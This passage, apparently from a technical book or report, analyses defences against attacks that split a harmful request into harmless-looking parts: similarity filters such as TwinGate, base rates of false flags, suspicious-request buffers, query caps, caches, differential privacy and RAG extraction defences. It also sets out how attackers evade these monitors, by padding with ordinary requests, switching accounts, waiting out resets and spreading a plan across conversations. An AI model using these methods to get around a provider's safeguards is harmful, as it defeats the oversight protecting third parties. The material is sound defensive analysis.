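Asking the same thing again usually gains an attacker little, as with the coat, but it helps when answers are unreliable. When answers were right 63% of the time, a majority vote needed about 80 of them, so a filter that allowed only three versions of the question would leave the attacker far short. Similar questions can also help when each asks about something new, as with the digits of the code. A filter that compares wording can't distinguish these cases. Overlap limits on database queries come closer to what matters because they compare the records that each query covers.

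### Training a filter to connect the parts

TwinGate tries to solve the problem of the ransomware script by changing what counts as similar. Its designers took about 8,700 harmful requests from collections used in safety testing and had three language models split them into parts. They kept a split only if the parts looked safe separately and the combined answers were harmful. They then trained an embedding model to give the parts of one task similar vectors and to keep the vectors of harmless requests away from them.

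The training data also included each harmful request in its undivided form. The script and the payment page may not be directly related, but each has some relation to a request for ransomware, so training moves both closer to that request and therefore to each other. Training without the undivided requests made the filter perform substantially worse. The tests didn't include them, because a real attacker wouldn't send them.

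A model trained to group requests so aggressively will group some harmless ones too. TwinGate therefore runs a general embedding model beside the trained one. If the general model finds that a request nearly repeats an earlier one, the filter gives it the same verdict as the earlier one. Otherwise, the trained model searches requests from all users for a related one, and the filter blocks the new request if there is even one match.

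This reverses the basic filter's rule. A near-copy of an allowed request passes no matter how many times people have sent it, so the shop can keep sorting its reviews. An attacker's request would also pass if it matched one the filter had already allowed.

On harmful tasks it had not seen in training, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of them, while blocking under 0.2% of harmless requests. Its designers also tested how the result changed if the filter waited for more matches:

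| Matches needed for a block | Share of harmful tasks interrupted | Average position of the first blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

Even if a single match is enough to trigger a block, the attacker gets 1.65 answers on average before the first block. The first part of a task normally goes through because the filter has no earlier part to match it with.

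Sun, Li and colleagues then ran a program that automatically splits up harmful tasks and tries again when a request fails. Its success rate fell from about 99% without a defence to 9% with TwinGate. The rate rose to 16% when another model reworded each request, and to 18% when the attacker had a copy of the trained embedding model. These rates are lower than the first test would suggest, because the program's failed attempts stayed in the history and gave the filter more to match.

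Those are good results, but Sun, Li and colleagues removed duplicates from the test data, while acknowledging that real traffic contains a massive volume of them. The general embedding model should let harmless duplicates through, but the 0.2% figure doesn't measure whether it does.

The other condition is enough memory to store past requests. One of the graphics processors used to test TwinGate could hold 6 million requests, which is 100 minutes of history at 1,000 requests per second, the rate in the storage test. TwinGate can cover a longer period by merging similar old requests into one entry. It kept most of its accuracy with room for only a quarter of the requests, even when the parts of each task were as far apart as possible, but did much worse with room for a tenth. A larger service could add processors, at a cost that grows with its traffic and the length of history it keeps.

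### The same filter on different traffic

In August 2026, Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested the published version of TwinGate on tasks from their own benchmark. Two of them had also worked on TwinGate. They allowed the filter to wrongly block at most 1% of matched requests, which are harmless requests for the same thing an attacker needs, and at most 0.5% of ordinary traffic.

Settings that met the cap on matched requests still blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic. The setting that met both caps blocked nothing, so every attack succeeded.

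Part of the explanation is how the filter was set up. It received only the first 64 tokens of each request, although a typical attack request in the benchmark had about 1,300 and a typical matched request nearly 1,800. In almost all the matched requests, 33 of those 64 tokens were a shared introduction, so for these requests the filter compared templates more than questions. The filter also used a fast approximate search, which found the true nearest earlier request for only 17% of the attack requests.

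Sun, Zhao and colleagues fixed these faults and measured how well the trained embedding model recognised what an attacker needs. It scored a request for part of a protected task above an ordinary request 78% of the time, up from 47% before the repair (chance is 50%). But it still had no setting that met both caps and blocked anything. All the attack requests, and 99.96% of the matched ones, had an earlier neighbour with a similarity of 0.999 or more, so no threshold could separate the two groups well.

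The repaired filter also did no better than chance at telling attack requests from matched ones. It would be unreasonable to fault the filter for this, since both kinds of request are for the same thing and differ only in who later combines the answers.

The replication shows how badly a threshold can transfer, but it doesn't show that TwinGate's original results were wrong. TwinGate's designers had tested it on requests prepared in the same way as the training data, apart from one test with an unfamiliar splitting model, in which it did only slightly worse. The benchmark consisted of long programming requests, and many of the matched ones were near-duplicates of each other. An operator who installed the filter with its published settings would have to measure false blocks again on the service's own traffic, both for ordinary requests and for those close to a protected subject.

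### How many flagged users are attackers

Even a filter that performs well on the right traffic can flag mostly innocent users when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers, and a filter flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and 9,999 innocent users, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is an attacker.

In general,

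share of flags that are correct = (*A* × *d*) ÷ (*A* × *d* + *I* × *f*)

where *A* is the number of attackers, *d* the share of them that the filter flags, *I* the number of innocent users, and *f* the share of those that it flags. Because *I* is ten thousand times larger than *A* here, a small change in *f* matters far more than a large change in *d*. Perfect detection would add ten attackers to the list and leave the 9,999 innocent users on it.

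Security researchers call this the base-rate problem, and Sun, Zhao and colleagues cite work from 2000 on how it affects the detection of computer intrusions. For comparison, Balashov and colleagues built a detector of multi-turn attacks that uses the similarity between successive requests as one of several signals. On conversations made up in their laboratory, it caught 90% of attacks when they allowed it to flag 10% of harmless conversations, and 75% when they allowed 5%. The table applies those rates to the million users, along with some better ones:

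| Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Number of attackers | Number of innocent users | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 75% | 5% | 75 | 49,995 | 0.15% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

If the filter flags 0.1% of innocent users, eleven of every twelve flagged users are still innocent. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could flag only about one innocent user in 11,000.

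A false-block rate per request, such as TwinGate's, understates how often individual users are affected. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless requests, and the errors fall at random, someone who sends fifty requests a day has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false block that day. At 1,000 requests per second, the service would wrongly block about 173,000 requests a day. In practice, the errors would fall mostly on customers who use templates and agents. These may be among the operator's largest customers, but exempting them would give attackers a reason to become customers of that kind.

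How much this matters depends on what the service does after a flag. Cancelling every flagged account in the 1% case would remove 90 attackers and 9,999 customers. Reviewing each account for ten minutes would take nearly 1,700 hours. Rejecting a single request does less harm, and the user can carry on with something else.

The number of users also matters. In an office of 500 people with one attacker, the same filter would flag about five innocent employees and probably the attacker, and a manager could look into all six in an hour.

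A large service can apply a second test to the users the first one flags. If that test also catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent users, 81 attackers and about 100 innocent users remain flagged. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A second test that also relied on similarity would probably flag the shop with the template again.

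## Ordinary questions in between, and answers kept for later

When attackers are one user in ten thousand, most of the users a filter flags are innocent. An attacker can create a similar imbalance within a single account by mixing ordinary requests with those meant to extract information. The ordinary requests hide the extraction from some detectors, but they also count toward a query cap.

### What a short memory misses

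Suppose a detector checks a user's last 30 requests together for signs that they add up to something harmful. If an attacker sends the twelve parts of a task in a row, those 30 requests will eventually include all twelve, but if the attacker sends 19 ordinary requests after each part, they will never include more than two.

Padding weakens the detector by lowering the share of suspicious requests, here to one in 20, and by pushing earlier ones out of its window. Extending the window to 240 requests would include all twelve parts again, but the detector would then have to distinguish them from 228 harmless requests.

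If a filter counts close matches instead of measuring their share of all requests, unrelated questions don't lower its result. Someone who asks about the coat three times, with questions about spreadsheets in between, produces as many matches as someone who asks only about the coat. Padding helps against such a filter only if the filter stores a limited number of requests, because new requests then push out older ones.

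### Fifty questions chosen to be refused

Brown and colleagues tested padding with the fifty biosecurity questions on which decomposition raised GPT-5's score to 50.6%. The questions come from their Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a procedure for producing questions that an attacker can't answer without the service's help. GPT-4.1 took multiple-choice questions from a public test of hazardous knowledge and rewrote them to be harder and more dangerous. A new question had to pass three filters:

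1. Several strong models willing to answer harmful questions all chose the same answer.
2. A safety-trained model, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, refused the question.
3. Weaker models that anyone can download got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

The main text gives 4,800 initial candidates, of which 4,042 passed the first filter and 1,227 the second. An appendix gives 7,500 candidates over three rounds. On either count, about 1% or fewer survived. The answer key is based on agreement between models, so some of its answers may be wrong.

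In the decomposition attack, a weak model splits the question into parts and works out the final answer from the protected model's replies, using at most twelve calls. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the parts, though it answered hardly any of the questions when asked directly.

The parts of a decomposed question are hard to recognise one at a time. Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The harmless requests were parts of questions from the original public test, which the models almost never refuse. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of decomposed questions. Further training on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

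A rolling window, which gives the classifier a user's most recent requests together, worked well when half of them were harmful but failed when users padded them with more harmless requests. The window can't be lengthened indefinitely, because a classifier can read only so much text at once. At 1,000 tokens per request, a classifier that reads 32,000 tokens has room for about 30 requests.

### Keeping the most suspicious requests

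Brown and colleagues instead propose a buffer that keeps each user's most suspicious requests rather than the latest ones. The classifier scores every request on its own, and the buffer holds up to 30 with the highest scores. A request for a recipe can't push out an earlier part of the task, because the recipe request gets a lower score. A second classifier, or the same one again, is then run on the buffer and labels the user harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the service refuses that user's later requests.

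They tested the buffer on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. With the trained Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general model that is better at reasoning over many requests, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

Padding still raised false positives sharply with every classifier. The next table gives the share of flags that were correct when the detector was set to catch 90% of the harmful cases:

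| Harmful share of the attacker's requests | Correct flags, requests judged singly | Correct flags, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

When one request in 100 is harmful, flagging single requests at random would be right 1% of the time, so 1.5% is hardly an improvement. The buffer's results stay about the same as the padding increases, but more than four out of five of its flags are wrong even when one request in ten is harmful. The paper calls the share of flags that are wrong a false positive rate, which normally means the share of innocent users flagged. The two can be very different, and the share of wrong flags also depends on how many attackers the test included.

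The scores on single requests limit what the buffer can do. With an AUC of 0.76, a harmful request scores below 24% of harmless ones on average. In a history of 240 requests, twelve of them harmful, that is about 55 of the 228 harmless requests, and the buffer holds only 30 requests. Some of the twelve would get in, but probably not all. Padding made of everyday questions might be easier to screen out, since the harmless requests in the test were technical questions.

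A buffer of this kind also becomes less fair to innocent users over time. If 1% of a harmless user's requests look suspicious by chance, the buffer contains about four of them after 400 requests and is full of them after 3,000. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. Ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused many false blocks. Removing duplicates and showing the final classifier only the most suspicious requests in each group reduced the problem. Deleting old entries would also help innocent users, but it would help patient attackers too.

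The per-user buffer relies on the provider being able to trace every request to the user who sent it, even across sessions. An attacker who changes accounts starts again with an empty buffer, though Brown and colleagues point out that new accounts cost money, take effort to create and may look unusual.

### What padding costs under a cap

A cap counts padding like any other request. If a share *s* of the requests is useful, a task that needs *N* answers takes

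total requests = *N* ÷ *s*

If only one request in 20 is useful to the attacker, a task that needs twelve useful requests takes 240 in total. Under a quota of 100 requests a day, the attacker finishes on the third day instead of the first. If the quota resets at midnight, an attacker who starts shortly before midnight on the first day can finish shortly after midnight on the third, little more than 24 hours later.

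The delay depends on how much there is to extract. This table applies the same quota to a task from the benchmark of decomposition attacks, the twelve-call task, and the nine-digit code at 0.05 bits per answer:

| Useful requests | Finish without padding | One useful in 5 | One useful in 20 | One useful in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | First day | First day | First day | Fourth day |
| 12 | First day | First day | Third day | Twelfth day |
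| 591 | Sixth day | 30th day | 119th day | 591st day |

Making only one request in 20 useful adds no real delay to the smallest task in practice, since all 80 requests fit within a day's quota. The same padding adds nearly four months to the code task. A rate limit without a daily quota adds little time to either of the smaller tasks. The ten-credit token bucket would allow all 240 requests of the twelve-call task in 23 minutes.

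An operator can also use the detector's window to make padding more expensive. To keep two useful requests from ever appearing in the same window of *k* requests, the attacker has to send *k* − 1 ordinary ones between them. The task then takes (*N* − 1) × *k* + 1 requests:

| Window | Requests for a twelve-call task | Finish at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 331 | Fourth day |
| 100 | 1,101 | Twelfth day |
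| 1,000 | 11,001 | 111th day |

Together, the quota and the window delay the attacker by more than three months, provided that the detector can recognise two related parts among a thousand requests. If there were no quota, the attacker could get past even the longest window by sending extra requests, perhaps in an afternoon. The quota alone would allow all twelve calls on the first day, because the attacker wouldn't need padding.

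A cap on tokens is a weaker deterrent, because padding can be short. If a useful request and its answer take 2,000 tokens and an ordinary exchange takes 100, then 19 ordinary exchanges add only 1,900 tokens. An operator who wants padding to use up more of a user's limit should count requests as well.

### Measured prices, and padding at scale

Researchers have measured how many dummy requests an attacker needs to hide an attempt to copy an image classifier. *PRADA* (2018) describes a detector that checks whether the distances between one client's pictures follow a bell curve, as those between ordinary pictures roughly do. An attacker who knew the detector's exact threshold needed between 3 and 10 dummy requests for every useful one. *FDINet* (2023) reports about 2.5 to 5.8 dummy requests per useful one for a different detector.

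Both are minimum estimates. The PRADA calculation assumed that the attacker could produce pictures at exactly the right distances, but several simple ways of producing them failed. With ten dummies for each, twelve useful requests become 132, which a quota of 100 a day would delay only until the second day. PRADA needs at least 100 requests from a client before it starts checking, so it would never examine the twelve requests if they were sent without padding.

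The same limitation is larger in a recent detector for language models. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare windows of 1,500 requests with samples of past ordinary traffic. The detector turns the requests into vectors and computes

difference = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the sample − 2 × average similarity between them

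Similarity here is a score that falls as two vectors move apart. If both groups come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. A large difference means the window contains an unusual mixture of requests, even if each one looks normal. The operator sets the threshold by comparing samples of ordinary traffic with each other, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

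Liu and colleagues tested it on fourteen combinations of extracting and ordinary requests. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless windows, and padding affected detection as follows:

| Extracting share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 5% (1 in 20) | 59% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

A campaign to copy a model is hard to hide from a test like this. The smallest of the three campaigns Anthropic described had 150,000 exchanges. If one request in 20 were useful, it would need 3 million requests, enough to fill 2,000 windows. The 59% is an average over easier and harder kinds of extraction, though, so more windows won't necessarily expose the hardest kinds. The twelve-call task is easier to hide. Its 240 requests don't fill one window, and in a window shared with other users, the twelve useful requests would make up 0.8% of the total, far below the smallest share tested.

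Windows that cover many users also have the weakness that other people's requests act as padding, which the attacker then doesn't have to send. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid attacks on computer systems in simulated traffic from many accounts. With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, their monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2% to 3% of harmless conversations. With a hundred times as many, one setting caught 66% and wrongly refused something in 1.5%, while a stricter setting caught 85% and wrongly refused something in 4.3%. In both cases the monitor did better than one that judged each conversation alone.

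An attacker who can easily get new identities may skip padding. In experiments by Sun, Zhao and colleagues, automated attackers that could use either settled on a fresh identity for every request and no padding.

### Answers the attacker keeps

In the party example, two answers reduce the sixteen restaurants to four. If the service then suspends the employee for a week, four still remain when the employee returns. Stored answers, the replies an attacker has kept outside the service, don't expire when a conversation ends. Balashov and colleagues define the attacker's remaining uncertainty in terms of all the answers received so far, regardless of the time between them.

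The service's memory is much less durable. Conversations end or grow longer than the model can read, and the filter's record expires. This may even help the attacker, because it removes the evidence connecting the next question to earlier ones. A cooling-off period is useful mainly if someone investigates during it.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack that relies on this kind of storage. A weaker model holds the full plan and gives a stronger model narrow tasks in separate conversations, so no single conversation contains the full plan. A database stores the results. The weaker model solved none of a set of difficult security exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them with the stronger model's help.

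A filter on repeats can also miss a careful attacker, who saves each answer and never has to ask the same question again. Such an attacker needs to repeat questions only for something like a jailbreak search or a majority vote.

Even then, an attacker who keeps the results can wait for the filter to clear its record. Li and colleagues simulated this against Blacklight, their filter for image classifiers. The attacker stopped after each rejection and resumed from the same point after the next reset. The fastest attack needed 1,125 queries and 1,092 resets, about one query per reset, which would take three years if the filter reset daily. At the same pace, a task that needs twelve similar requests would take twelve days.

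An operator can make stored answers worthless by changing the secret. If the party moves to another restaurant, the employee has to start again. Suppose the nine-digit code changes every midnight, when the quota of 100 questions also resets. At 0.05 bits per answer, the attacker learns at most 5 of the code's 29.9 bits before it changes, which on average leaves about 31 million candidates. The quota then limits both how fast an attacker with one account can learn and how much they can learn about each code. Changing the secret doesn't protect a novel or dangerous knowledge, because the stored answers remain true.

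### Answers the service keeps

Many providers also save answers in a semantic cache to avoid the cost of running the model again. The cache compares each new question with earlier ones, much as a similarity filter does, but when it finds a match, it returns the saved answer instead of blocking the request.

Returning a saved answer to a repeated prompt can remove the benefit of asking again. An attacker who needs a majority vote over about 80 answers, each right 63% of the time, gets 80 copies of the first answer and is still only 63% sure. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT's training data depended on getting different replies to the same prompt, so permanently saved answers would have limited it to one reply per prompt.

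The saved answer has to last as long as the secret matters, and the attacker must not be able to get a new one by starting a new session. Caches built to save money don't usually need either property. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes a cache that keeps an answer for five minutes, holds up to 50 answers for each web page, and has a separate store for each session to protect privacy. With that design, an attacker could collect 80 independent answers in under seven hours by waiting for each one to expire, or sooner by opening new sessions. If a full cache drops its oldest entry, the ordinary questions in between can also push out a saved answer.

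Making saved answers permanent and sharing them across the service would close those gaps but create other problems. A reply written for one user might expose that user's private information to others. Anyone who tried to regenerate a poor answer would get the same one back. An operator could limit the practice to questions about protected information, if the service can identify them.

Reworded questions are harder to deal with. The same web-search cache returns a saved answer when a new question's similarity to an earlier one is 0.90 or more. "Weather India" and "India weather forecast" score about 0.94, so the second question gets the first one's answer, but a rewording that scored 0.89 would get a fresh answer.

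With a lower threshold, the cache would give some users wrong answers. "Is the restaurant north of the river?" and "Is the restaurant south of the river?" have nearly identical wording but opposite answers. A looser rewording of the first question, such as "Would I have to cross the bridge to get there?", may score as less similar to it even if it asks for the same fact. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes the general point that if a question needing a different answer scores at least as high as a true rewording, any threshold that accepts the rewording also accepts the other question.

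The cache in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) reuses an answer only if the two questions are similar and name the same things, so a question about the iPhone 16 Pro doesn't get the price of the iPhone 16. On 20 difficult pairs of questions, a cache that checked only similarity would have reused the wrong answer every time, and the name check prevented 15 of those errors. It wouldn't distinguish a question about north of the river from one about south of the river unless it treated directions as names.

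*MemBoost* (2026) describes a trade-off between false hits, which give users wrong answers, and false misses, which lose savings. When the cache serves as a defence, a false miss gives the attacker another independent answer, so a miss rate that is acceptable for saving money may be too high for protection. The system in *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) handled over 97% of requests from its cache when only details such as the item varied, but 84%, with more errors, when the verbs varied too.

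If a cache of saved answers also missed 16% of rewordings, an attacker who needed 80 independent answers would have to ask about 500 times. Under a quota of 100 a day, that takes five days instead of one. The 16% figure comes from a test of ordinary variation, and someone deliberately trying to avoid a match would probably succeed more often. The delay also depends on counting cached replies towards the quota. If an operator exempts them because serving them takes almost no computation, the delay disappears, and an attacker can repeat one harmless question as filler without using up the quota.

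## When a limit on questions comes with a guarantee

A query cap guarantees a delay only if the operator knows the most that one answer can reveal, and nobody knows this for free text. In the 1970s, researchers studied a simpler case, the statistical database, where they could calculate that maximum exactly. A statistical database holds records about individuals but gives users only counts, totals and averages for groups. For example, a personnel department might let analysts ask for the total salary of any group of staff but not for one person's salary. To keep individual salaries secret, the researchers considered limiting how many questions an analyst could ask and how many people any two questions could have in common. This overlap limit is like a similarity filter, except that it compares the people each question covers, not the wording.

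### Three totals that reveal three salaries

Suppose a database refuses to give a total for one person, and allows no two questions to have more than one person in common. An analyst asks for these totals:

| Question | Total salary |
|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | $70,000 |
| Ben and Cara | $90,000 |
| Ann and Cara | $80,000 |

Any two of these questions share only one person, so the database answers all three. The first and third totals add up to $150,000, which includes Ann's salary twice and Ben's and Cara's once each. Subtracting the second total leaves $60,000, so Ann earns $30,000. Ben therefore earns $40,000 and Cara $50,000.

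No two of the answers reveal anybody's salary, so a rule that compares questions two at a time would allow all three questions, even though the three answers together reveal everyone's salary.

The rule works better when the groups are larger. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how many questions an analyst needs if every question covers a group of the same size:

questions ≥ 1 + (group size − salaries already known − 1) ÷ largest overlap allowed

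To isolate one salary, the analyst has to combine the totals so that every other unknown salary cancels. A salary that appears in only one total can't cancel, so nearly everyone in the first group must appear again in a later group. Each later group can include only a few of those people.

For the pairs above, the formula gives a minimum of two questions, one fewer than the analyst needs. For groups of 100 with at most one person in common, the minimum is 100. Dobkin and colleagues also describe a method that succeeds with 199 questions if the database has at least 9,901 people. If it has fewer than 5,050 people and the analyst knows no salaries beforehand, no number of such questions can reveal a salary, because the analyst runs out of people to fill the groups.

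That guarantee holds, but it makes the database almost useless. Once the database has given the total salary of all staff, it can't give the total for women, because every woman is also in the first group. For this reason, Denning and Schlorer concluded in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983) that an overlap limit has "no practical interest". A looser limit protects much less. If groups of 100 can have 50 people in common, the minimum falls to three questions. Adam and Wortmann wrote in their 1989 survey, *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, that the minimum is no practical hindrance at typical settings.

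### Colleagues who compare answers

The guarantee also fails if the database checks each user's questions separately. Suppose Ann asks for the total salary of herself and 99 colleagues, and a friend asks for the total salary of the same 99 colleagues and Ben. Each has asked only one question, so neither has broken the overlap rule. But if they share the answers, Ann can work out Ben's salary from her own and the difference between the two totals.

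The formula is still correct. The two questions have 99 people in common and Ann knows one salary, so the minimum is 1 + 98 ÷ 99, which rounds up to two questions. The mistake was applying the limit of one shared person to each user's questions separately instead of to all the questions whose answers someone might combine. Adam and Wortmann list cooperation between users as one of the main weaknesses of overlap limits.

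Refusing questions about small groups doesn't help much either. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, published in the same journal issue as the formula, give the example of a college with twelve employees, whose database answers only questions about groups of two to ten. Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor. The five women earn $90,000 between them, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000. (The salaries are from the 1970s.)

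The larger groups are within the permitted size, and the subtraction leaves only Dodd's record. A tracker is a description of a group that makes this possible. Denning and colleagues found that almost every database has a general tracker, which works for any target and takes at most six questions.

Denning and Schlorer describe a more direct defence, called the audit expert. Unlike a query cap or a similarity filter, it tracks everything a user could work out from the totals so far, and refuses any question that would isolate one person. In the example of the three salaries, it would answer the first two questions and refuse the third. This tracking is possible because each total is an equation, and algebra determines what follows from a set of equations. There are no comparable rules for working out what follows from a set of sentences. Even for totals, the audit expert prevents only exact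 disclosure, so a user might still learn that a salary lies within a narrow range.

### A budget that doesn't refill

Another way to protect the records is to add a random error to each answer. Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* that this isn't enough if users can ask unlimited questions. Someone who asks about enough overlapping groups can reconstruct almost the whole database, unless the errors are large enough to make the answers nearly worthless.

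Limiting the total number of questions can make the errors smaller. Dwork and Nissim's *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* sets the limit well below the number of records, and the errors grow with the square root of the number of answers. Allowing four times as many answers therefore only doubles the errors, and strong trends in the data remain visible. But someone has to enforce the limit, which Dwork and Nissim call "beyond the scope of this work".

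Differential privacy, a later definition, turns the limit into a budget. The aim, as Microsoft's *database privacy* puts it informally, is for a system to behave in essentially the same way whether or not any one person's data is in it. More exactly, take two databases that differ in one person's record. An answer costs at most ε if no possible reply is more than *e*^ε times as likely with one database as with the other. (Here ε is a cost, not the error rate it stood for in Fano's inequality.)

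At a privacy loss of 0.1, the factor is about 1.11. If the database draws a new random error for each answer, the probability of a series of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. The probability of a pair of answers can therefore differ by a factor of up to *e*^0.1 × *e*^0.1, or *e*^0.2. The exponents add, so a budget of 1 allows ten answers at 0.1 each.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient has diabetes. The table shows how confident the attacker can become, even if they already know every other patient's record:

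| Answers at 0.1 each | Total cost | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 20 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% |

An operator can answer more questions from the same budget by making each answer less accurate. With a standard method, a count that uses 0.1 units of the budget is off by 10 on average, and one that uses 0.01 units is off by 100. A budget of 1 therefore allows ten fairly accurate counts or a hundred rough ones.

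This budget can't reset each day like a daily quota, because the attacker still has the earlier answers. Once it runs out, the database has to stop answering permanently or start again with different records. Two users with separate budgets of 1 can also pool their answers, which moves them from the second row of the table to the third. The guarantee holds only if there is a known limit on how much of the budget each answer uses and everyone who might pool answers shares one budget. A database can meet the second condition with a single budget for all its users, but a chat service with a million users that did the same could give them only ten answers in total.

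### Information censorship

Glukhov and colleagues adapted the idea of a budget to language models. Their leakage score reflects how much more confident an attacker becomes in a forbidden answer, and they average it over the replies the service might give. A defence provides information censorship if this average stays at or below a chosen limit, ε, for every permitted series of questions and every attacker the operator has allowed for.

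The average counts only an attacker's gains in confidence about forbidden answers as leakage. An ordinary measure of information would also include gains in confidence about things the operator is happy for people to believe.

No operator can check every possible series of questions. Glukhov and colleagues therefore start from a defence that limits each single answer to ε, and add up the leakage over *N* answers:

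total leakage ≤ *N* × ε + dependence between the answers

The last term accounts for harmless answers that combine into a harmful one. Suppose an employee has no idea which side of the river the party restaurant or a nearby hotel is on. In one conversation, the assistant says that the two are on the same side. In another, it says that the hotel is on the north side. Neither reply alone gives the employee any information about which side the restaurant is on, but together they show that it is on the north side. The dependence term accounts for the whole leak, and a limit on each answer would not have prevented it.

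If the answers are independent once the secret is fixed, the dependence term is zero and the total should be at most *N* × ε. But the proof has a gap, because its last step sums over all possible answers while the score covers only the forbidden ones. The true total can slightly exceed the formula's bound.

For example, suppose an employee thinks there is a 60% chance that the company will close an office. If the closure is going ahead, the assistant declines to comment half the time and otherwise gives a reassuring reply. If it isn't, the assistant always gives the reassuring reply. The forbidden answer is that the office will close. One reply leaks 0.075 bits about that answer on average, and two independent replies leak more than twice as much, 0.161 bits. When replies are independent, the operator can restore the guarantee by setting ε for every belief the attacker might reach during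 the conversation, not only the one they start with.

### Leaving most questions unanswered

Glukhov and colleagues also propose a mechanism that meets the limit for single answers. For each question, the service picks at random whether to return the model's reply or something harmless, such as a blank. The chance of a real reply is

chance = ε ÷ the most that one real reply can leak

or 100% if that comes to more than 1.

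Suppose an assistant gives only yes/no answers about the nine-digit access code, so that each real answer leaks at most 1 bit. To reduce the average leak to 0.05 bits per question, the service has to leave 95% of questions unanswered, for honest users as well as attackers. An attacker needs 30 real answers to identify the code and would have to ask about 600 questions to get them, which is close to the minimum of 591 from Fano's inequality.

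The limit applies only to the average leak, which can hide a serious risk. If the assistant might recite the whole code, one reply can leak 29.9 bits. To keep the average at 0.05 bits per question, the service can then answer only about one question in 600 and must leave the rest blank. But an attacker who asks 100 questions on the first day has a 15% chance of seeing the entire code, whereas with yes/no answers the attacker would have about five of the 30 answers needed. Differential privacy avoids this weakness because it limits how much any possible reply can reveal.

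Glukhov and colleagues prove two results about how much usefulness a service loses through such protection. The first is specific to this mechanism. If blanks are worthless to users, the share of its usefulness that the service keeps equals the share of replies it does not blank out. In the yes/no example that is 5%, at least for questions where the operator applies the mechanism.

The second theorem applies to every defence that provides information censorship. It limits what an honest user can learn about a subject close to a forbidden one to ε plus two allowances, one for whatever the user wants to know that the forbidden answer wouldn't tell them, and one for information that makes an attacker more confident of permitted answers. A worried relative who wants to know how fraudsters win old people's trust is asking for almost the same thing as the fraudster, so the first allowance is small.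 Someone who asks for a soup recipe has a large allowance, and the theorem doesn't imply that the defence reduces what they can learn.

### What the guarantee requires for free text

To apply these results to an ordinary chat service, an operator would first need to list the forbidden questions and every answer that counts as forbidden. That may be possible for an access code. For knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, the operator would have to decide in advance which facts matter and in what combinations.

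The operator would also have to know what attackers might already know. An employee who knows that the hotel is on the north side can work out the restaurant's position from the first of the two replies about the river, while someone without that knowledge needs both.

The hardest quantity to find is the most that a single reply could leak, over every possible question. Testing can't establish this maximum because it reveals only the leaks that the tested questions provoke. This limitation applies to the measurements by Kaneko and Baldwin and to the experiments by Glukhov and colleagues.

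The guarantee assumes that an attacker learns nothing from the blank reply, which is true if the service chooses at random when to send it. If the assistant refuses only when a guess is close to the truth, the attacker can infer from a refusal that the guess was close.

An operator can meet most of these conditions by not allowing free-text replies about the protected subject. Suppose an assistant can respond to questions about an access code only with "yes", "no" or a refusal, and answers five such questions in total across all users. There are 243 possible series of five replies, so attackers can raise their chance of guessing the code from one in a billion to at most 243 in a billion, whatever questions they choose. This assumes that nothing else about the replies, such as how long they take, depends on the code. Because all users share the five questions, anyone can deliberately use them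 up and prevent others from asking.

### Making each answer reveal less

Most operators need free text, so they can lower the typical leak but can't guarantee a limit on it. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this. A RAG system searches a collection for the documents most relevant to a question and puts them in the model's context. The model can then use them to answer, but a user may also be able to extract them. The benchmark's four English collections are medical consultations, company emails, Harry Potter texts and Pokémon descriptions.

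Qi and colleagues tested six attacks. Five used text that influenced which documents the system retrieved, along with a command to repeat those documents. The sixth, IKEA, used ordinary-looking questions on topics likely to be in the collection, with no such command.

One defence used a language model to judge whether each question was an attempt to extract documents. It blocked most questions from the five attacks that gave commands but was ineffective against IKEA, whose questions did not look like extraction attempts. An instruction not to reveal private information also worked less well against IKEA than against the other attacks.

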